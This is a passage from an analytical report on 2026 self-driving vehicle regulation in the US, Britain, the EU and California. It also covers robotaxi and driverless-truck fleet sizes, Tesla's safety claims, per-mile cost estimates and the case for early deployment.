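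The conditions attached to the exemption give NHTSA much more power once the cars are running. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists some of them:

- Zoox must report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and must disclose major software releases.
- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The cars may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult.
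- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and Zoox must be able to stop every vehicle if the agency finds an imminent danger.

NHTSA therefore has tighter control over Zoox than over Waymo, whose fleet is far larger, because Zoox's car lacks a brake pedal. The difference does not depend on whose software drives better. Tesla hopes to avoid these conditions by certifying its two-seat Cybercab itself, and Axios reports that the Zoox decision should make this easier.

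Cathy Chase, who heads the campaign group Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios there was "no evidence yet" that automated vehicles are safe. Her claim is too strong for Waymo, given the insurance institute's results, but it is a fair objection to approving the expansion of Zoox, whose crash rate is still unknown.

### Rules still being written in Washington

NHTSA is rewriting the old standards so that cars without manual controls can comply. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on remote assistance, emergency responders and what a vehicle should do after a crash.

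Actual performance standards will take longer. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop them, according to its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. American law requires such standards to be objective, because each manufacturer has to be able to test its own vehicles and get the same result as the government. A rule that a car must brake for a dummy at a given speed would qualify, but a requirement to drive in a "careful and competent" way probably wouldn't.

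NHTSA says individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has updated the old standards. Companies like Zoox would then no longer need to accept monthly reports or a remote shutdown as conditions of an exemption. If this happens before the consortium finishes its work in about 2029, NHTSA will have given up its strongest form of control with no replacement ready.

Congress could fill the gap with the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026. The bill would set safety standards, allow cars without steering wheels and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The draft relied on safety cases, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies wouldn't routinely have to submit them to the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. If Congress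 also stopped California from asking for them, a company could launch without any official having read its safety case.

By mid-June, a House committee had passed a related bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (Holland & Knight, 2026). Baker Donelson later said the efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. In November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the wider transport bill (Wilson, 2026).

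### Before the first driverless trip

The systems differ most in what a company has to prove before it removes the driver:

| System | Evidence needed first | Which officials see it | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, once the full Act applies | Type approval, plus evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | National vehicle and transport officials | The Secretary of State |
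| European Union | Safety documentation, an audit and tests | One member state's approval authority | That authority, or the country where the vehicle runs |
| US federal law, ordinary controls | The maker's declaration that the equipment meets the standards | None, unless NHTSA asks | NHTSA, mainly through recalls |
| US federal law, exempted vehicle | Proof that the vehicle's equipment is as safe overall as a compliant car's | NHTSA | NHTSA, under the exemption |
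| California | Test miles and a safety case | The DMV | The DMV, or the CPUC for taxi services |

California's rules are closer to Britain's than to federal law. The DMV has also acted faster than NHTSA. It barred Waymo from freeways within a day of the traffic-break incident, while NHTSA took almost a year to question the school bus fix. A company launching in a state with looser rules may face no independent review of how its software drives.

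### Approve first or correct afterwards

The argument for correcting problems after vehicles are on the road is that people are also injured while safer vehicles are delayed. Waymo has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. If an approval process delayed 100 million miles of such driving and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 310 more injury crashes.

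Suppose a company launches a system twice as dangerous as human drivers. Over 100 million miles it would cause 377 extra injury crashes. A competent regulator would stop it sooner, perhaps after five million miles, when it would have had about 38 injury crashes, 19 more than human drivers would have had over the same distance. On these numbers, delaying every new system is worthwhile only if at least 94% of them are this dangerous.

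The British consultation's own evidence supports this argument. Its best evidence that automated vehicles can improve safety is Waymo's American crash record, which exists only because American regulators let the cars operate before anyone could prove they were safe.

But the calculation depends on danger showing up quickly in crash counts, and the fault behind Cruise's dragging crash didn't. Advance review is most valuable for rare and severe failures like that one. It is also a regulator's only chance to insist on an answer before the company has thousands of customers who would lose their rides.

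Approval tests have their own weakness, since manufacturers can design for them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European approval for years because their software detected the emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. Driving software could produce similarly misleading results without cheating, because developers who know which cut-ins an authority will stage will make sure the car handles those well. Reporting after approval is the best protection against this, which is a good reason for the UN regulation to require it.

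Software updates are difficult for both approaches. Waymo's school bus fault came from an ordinary release, long after its cars had permission to drive. Requiring approval for every update might have caught it, but it would also have kept the faulty version on the road while officials reviewed the fix. A sensible compromise would let companies install urgent fixes immediately but require advance review of any release that changes how the car predicts or responds to what other road users do.

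## How far deployment has got and what limits it

By November 2026 Waymo was running driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter, and giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. Three of those areas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, had opened only in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

The service is spread unevenly across its cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown of at least 3,800 cars, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and a few dozen each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. California had about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

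### Who runs with nobody aboard

Fleet totals can mislead, because a company may count cars that still carry an attendant. The table separates the two kinds of service.

| Company | Latest figure (2026) | Nobody from the company aboard | Staff aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 cars, October | 15 US metropolitan areas | Freeway tests |
| Tesla | 8 cars active in Austin in one week, September | Austin | San Francisco Bay Area |
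| Zoox | Up to 2,500 new cars a year allowed | Las Vegas, San Francisco | Tests in other cities |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | 30 cities, October | Shenzhen, Dubai | London tests |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 cars, September 30 | Large Chinese cities; invited riders in Zagreb | Ordinary Zagreb service |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 cars, October 31 | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi | Madrid tests |

Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later. It couldn't charge for rides until it got its federal exemption in July 2026.

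Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reported about 34 million automated kilometres (21 million miles) for the third quarter but gave no ride count, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). By comparison, Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began testing in London in July with Uber and Lyft, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

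Pony.ai and WeRide are expanding abroad by having local partners buy and run the cars. This saves them capital but makes it hard to tell how many cars have been firmly ordered. 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*, reports that Uber and others have committed to more than 4,000 Pony.ai cars. The company's own filing, Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), is the safer source, and it describes the same 4,000 as still under negotiation.

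Driverless trucks number in the dozens. Kodiak had 35 in the Permian Basin in mid-2026, and its customer there has ordered 100. Aurora had 25 at the end of July, most of them with an observer. Roush hoped to be fitting Aurora's system to trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by December, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

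Buses are further behind. WeRide has taken the safety attendant off a small bus at Zurich Airport, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), but an airport is a much easier place to drive than a city bus route.

### Tesla's robotaxi

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, without lidar, and a neural network turns the images into driving commands. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin opened in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Tesla gave its first rides without one in January 2026. By August the Austin fleet seemed to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

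In July Tesla's AI chief claimed that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla hasn't said which incidents count as notable. Even if the phrase means no injury crashes, human drivers with the crash rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and would have none 29% of the time.

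Tesla announced on September 3 that its robotaxis had passed a million unsupervised miles, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, but it gave no matching crash count. A million miles without an injury would be much stronger evidence of safety, since human drivers would go that far without one only about 4% of the time. Less than three weeks later, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported that only eight cars had been active in Austin over the previous week.

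Tesla's earlier, supervised record looks worse. Electrek counted 14 crashes in Austin by mid-January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. Waymo reported 6.0 per million in California in the third quarter, counting any contact, however slight. The reporting rules differ and the Tesla mileage is an extrapolation, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A monitor was aboard for nearly all of Tesla's miles and may have prevented other crashes.

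Several things stand in the way of a proper crash rate:

- Tesla gives its mileage as occasional round totals, not by month and city as the insurance institute's researchers want.
- For much of the first year it had NHTSA black out the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders couldn't sort scrapes in car parks from serious failures.
- Supervised and unsupervised miles measure different things, and the mix kept changing.
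- The fleet is tiny. 吴 (2026), in *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？*, noted in July that Tesla seemed to have the best crash record in the country, but on nothing like Waymo's mileage.

A person may drive a Level 4 car away remotely once it has stopped safely. Remote interventions therefore count against Tesla's claim that its cars are Level 4 only if the operators had to step in to prevent a crash. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) finds five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports and concludes that the cars may not be Level 4, but that doesn't follow from the interventions alone.

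Motorhead also treats city driving as much harder than highway driving, citing 414 city and 536 highway crashes with airbag deployments among Tesla owners using driver assistance. City roads made up 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's safety reports, so there were between 7% and 37% more such crashes per city mile than per highway mile, a smaller difference than one might expect. These figures are weak evidence about driverless cars because the owners were supervising.

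### Tesla's case for cameras

People drive using their eyes, so cameras must in principle capture enough information. Tesla argues that adding lidar creates conflicts between sensors, and that the important thing is to learn from rare events, which millions of customers' cars can record. Software that doesn't depend on detailed maps could also be deployed quickly in a new city. If all this works, Tesla can build far more cars than Waymo can.

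The data argument is the best of the arguments for leaving out lidar. The argument that people drive using their eyes is weaker, because robotaxis are supposed to drive better than people, and lidar measures distance directly in the dark. Leaving out lidar also saves a taxi company little money, since removing $10,000 of sensors from a car that will drive 300,000 miles saves about three cents a mile. But $10,000 is a lot of money for a private buyer, so leaving out lidar makes more sense for the cars Tesla sells than for its taxis.

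Lidar systems are also getting cheaper. Pony.ai has cut the cost of its driving equipment by 70% in its latest generation, according to *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

### Why the old forecasts missed

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lyft's president, 2016: driverless cars will provide most of its rides by 2021 | Nearly all its rides still had human drivers |
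| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018: up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production | About 4,000 Waymo cars of all models by October 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| Aurora, 2021: driverless trucks in commercial service by the end of 2023 | April 2025, with an observer back within weeks |

Forecasters underestimated the remaining work because they saw cars handle ordinary traffic and assumed the rest would take a similar effort. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and has to get that down to one every million miles. If its engineers halve the rate each year, which would be very good progress, they will need almost seven years, and the car will seem nearly finished to a passenger the whole time.

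The forecasts also left out work other than programming. Companies have to assemble the safety case, build depots, train remote staff and persuade regulators, and much of this can't start until the software works well. A single crash can undo years of this work, as it did at Cruise. Companies raising money had little reason to emphasize either the work or the risk of such a setback.

The 2018 forecasts were wrong mainly about dates and scale. Waymo grew from about 150,000 rides a week in October 2024 to more than half a million two years later, so sceptics who concluded from Cruise's collapse that robotaxis had no future were wrong too.

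### What a taxi mile costs

Hubbard's figures for California give a rough estimate of how much Waymo's cars drive without a rider. In the third quarter, they drove 33.3 million miles there and gave 4.08 million rides, or 8.2 miles of driving per ride. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so the cars had no rider for the other 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

The roughly 2,150 cars in the state each averaged about 170 miles a day. The staffing level comes from Waymo's figure of 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars. The prices below are assumptions.

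| Cost | Basis | Per mile driven |
|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $100,000 over 300,000 miles | $0.33 |
| Remote assistance | 70 agents per 3,000 cars, $40 an hour | $0.13 |
| Depot and roadside staff | One on duty per 15 cars, $35 an hour | $0.33 |
| Electricity | 0.5 kWh at $0.24 | $0.12 |
| Insurance, repairs and depot space | | $0.30 |
| Total | | $1.21 |

That comes to $2.32 for each mile with a rider, or about $10 a ride. A human driver paid $25 an hour and averaging 15 mph over a shift would cost $1.67 a mile in wages alone, so a self-driving taxi can cost less than a human-driven one even if the car is expensive. Cutting empty miles back to 41.1% would lower the cost to $2.05 per rider mile. A $30,000 car, roughly what Baidu says its own model costs, would lower it to $1.88.

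Waymo's San Francisco fares averaged about $20 in 2025, according to the price comparison company Obi. If Waymo cleared $10 on every ride, half a million rides a week would earn it about $260 million a year. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company has just arranged $5 billion of debt. If Waymo borrowed it all at an assumed 6%, interest would be $300 million a year, more than the rides would earn even before engineering costs.

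The Chinese companies face the same arithmetic with lower fares. Pony.ai says each car now covers its own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but as 虎嗅网 points out, this leaves out research and new cities. Its operating expenses were $76.6 million in the quarter, or about $300 per robotaxi per day. If each car cleared $20 a day, Pony.ai would need around 42,000 of them to break even, 15 times its present fleet. (Some of the expense belongs to its trucks, so the true number is lower.)

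WeRide says its Guangzhou cars cover their costs, at 21 trips a day each, but it doesn't publish the profit per car. It spent 1.45 times its revenue on research, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). WeRide's finance chief says it has enough cash for more than four years. At the rate the cash fell in the first nine months of 2026, it would run out in about 17 months, so the company is presumably counting on much lower spending or much higher sales.

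### What a truck mile costs

The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, put the cost of running a truck at about $2.26 a mile in 2024. The driver's pay and benefits made up almost exactly $1.00. Suppose a developer charges 75 cents a mile for the driving system and its remote support, and inspections and roadside help add 10 cents:

| | Human driver | Driverless | Driverless with observer |
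|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or observer | $1.00 | – | $1.00 |
| Driving system and support | – | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Everything else | $1.26 | $1.26 | $1.26 |
| Total per mile | $2.26 | $2.11 | $3.11 |

A carrier that saves 15 cents a mile would save about $34,000 a year on each truck that drives the 225,000 miles a year Aurora plans. Being able to run the truck nearly around the clock is probably the bigger attraction.

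The cost of local driving at each end of the trip can easily cancel the saving. Using a local driver to fetch the trailer and deliver it, at $150 each time, adds $1.25 a mile between Dallas and Houston but only 30 cents a mile on a 1,000-mile run to Phoenix. That explains why Aurora wants longer routes and trucks that can drive to the customer's gate.

### What else slows expansion

A larger fleet needs more remote agents unless the software improves. Waymo's cars in California needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter, the same rate as in the second. At Waymo's present ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 agents on duty at any moment, which would require about 2,000 employees. Waymo could bear the expense, but it would also need enough spare agents for the next blackout.

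A robotaxi fleet that stops for ten snowy days a year loses less than 3% of its operating time, but those are days when people most want a taxi. If robotaxis have by then put human taxi drivers out of business, no one will be available to fill in. Waymo's public service in Denver will be its first to operate through a real winter.

Each new city needs mapping, supervised driving and a check for unusual local conditions. Expanding within a city already served is much easier. In one week of October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That was about a sixth of the total area it covered in September.

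Regulators can also stop a company that has solved its other problems. On the night of March 31, 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into moving traffic. Some emergency call buttons failed and other vehicles reportedly ran into the stopped cars, according to *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026). Police blamed a system fault. China suspended robotaxi authorisations and resumed them only in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). California's freeway order had a similar effect on a smaller scale, and *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (CNA, 2026) called it a setback to Waymo's expansion.

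Public trust matters more for getting permission to operate than for finding passengers. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, yet Waymo had its busiest month in California in September 2026. A taxi company can do very well with a small share of the population as customers. But people who never ride in the cars still vote, and in February 2026 New York's governor dropped a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support.

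### Should they deploy when only slightly safer?

Kalra and Groves of RAND argued for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios, deploying earlier saved more lives, often hundreds of thousands over several decades.

Most of the benefit of early deployment depends on how fast the cars improve, as a simplified calculation shows. If 40,000 people die on the roads each year and automated cars do a tenth of the driving, 4,000 deaths a year are at stake. In this example, the cars start 10% safer than human drivers and improve by ten percentage points a year, and the alternative is to wait eight years until they are 90% safer. Starting now saves 400 lives in the first year, 800 in the second and 14,400 over the eight years. If the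 cars stay only 10% safer until the better version arrives, the total is 3,200.

In the first year the automated cars still kill 3,600 people, some of whom would have survived with human drivers. A lower average death rate doesn't comfort a family whose child dies because software misread a crossing. But the families of people killed while deployment is delayed have just as strong a complaint, even though nobody can identify them.

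Consent is a more difficult problem, because the passenger chooses the robotaxi but the cyclist beside it does not. People already impose risks on cyclists by driving, so the lack of consent can't rule out automated cars altogether. But it counts against a fleet that makes its passengers safer by putting cyclists at greater risk, which Britain's draft safety principles try to prevent.

Early deployment could also destroy the trust it depends on. If a terrible crash led to a ban that delayed the 90%-safer cars by five years, 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 lives would be lost, more than the 14,400 saved by starting early. On these numbers, an early start is still worthwhile unless the chance of such a ban exceeds 80%. If the cars don't improve in the meantime, the threshold drops to 18%, and a risk that high is uncomfortably plausible after Cruise and Wuhan.

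RAND's 10% rule also can't be applied in practice, because a fleet with 10% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark would need to drive about 160 million miles to have a good chance of proving the difference. A fleet with 80% fewer would need less than two million. Regulators would do better to start with small fleets, let them grow only if they show a large advantage early, and check separately for rare faults that crash counts miss.

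### Forecasts now on record

| Vehicle | Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis | 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 | Factories, depots and passengers all keep pace |
| Pony.ai taxis | 3,500 cars in 20 cities by the end of 2026 | 732 more cars in three months, and partners who keep buying |
| WeRide taxis | Commercial service in Madrid by the end of 2026 | A quick move from road tests to paying riders |
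| Kodiak trucks | Driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026 | No failed tests in the last part of its safety case |
| Aurora trucks | 2027 revenue 150% above the late-2026 level | Roush delivers, and the new trucks run without observers |
| Japanese buses and shuttles | Over 100 local driverless services by the 2027 fiscal year | Towns can afford them, and attendants can leave |

Stumpf's figures for Waymo come from the news site Semafor's interviews with unnamed people. The 2026 figure looks out of reach, because it required about 4,000 more cars in ten weeks. Waymo had also aimed for a million rides a week by the end of the year, and in mid-November it was at little more than half that. The 2027 figure is possible, but Waymo would need about 2.5 million rides a week to keep 20,000 cars as busy as its current ones. Its California cars already drive almost half their miles without a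 rider, so Waymo may find it harder to attract riders than to add cars.

Pony.ai's target is the most believable of the taxi forecasts because its cars are in mass production. WeRide may well open in Madrid on time, but it got its Spanish testing licence only in September (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*), so its first cars there will probably have a safety operator aboard.

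Aurora's revenue forecast, which FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October, starts from a very small base. In February, the company planned to end 2026 with more than 200 driverless trucks, eight times its July fleet. If Roush reaches a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in December, that would be about 83 trucks that month.

Japan's target is nominally the easiest to meet, because a golf cart on a former railway line counts as a service, just as a city bus would.
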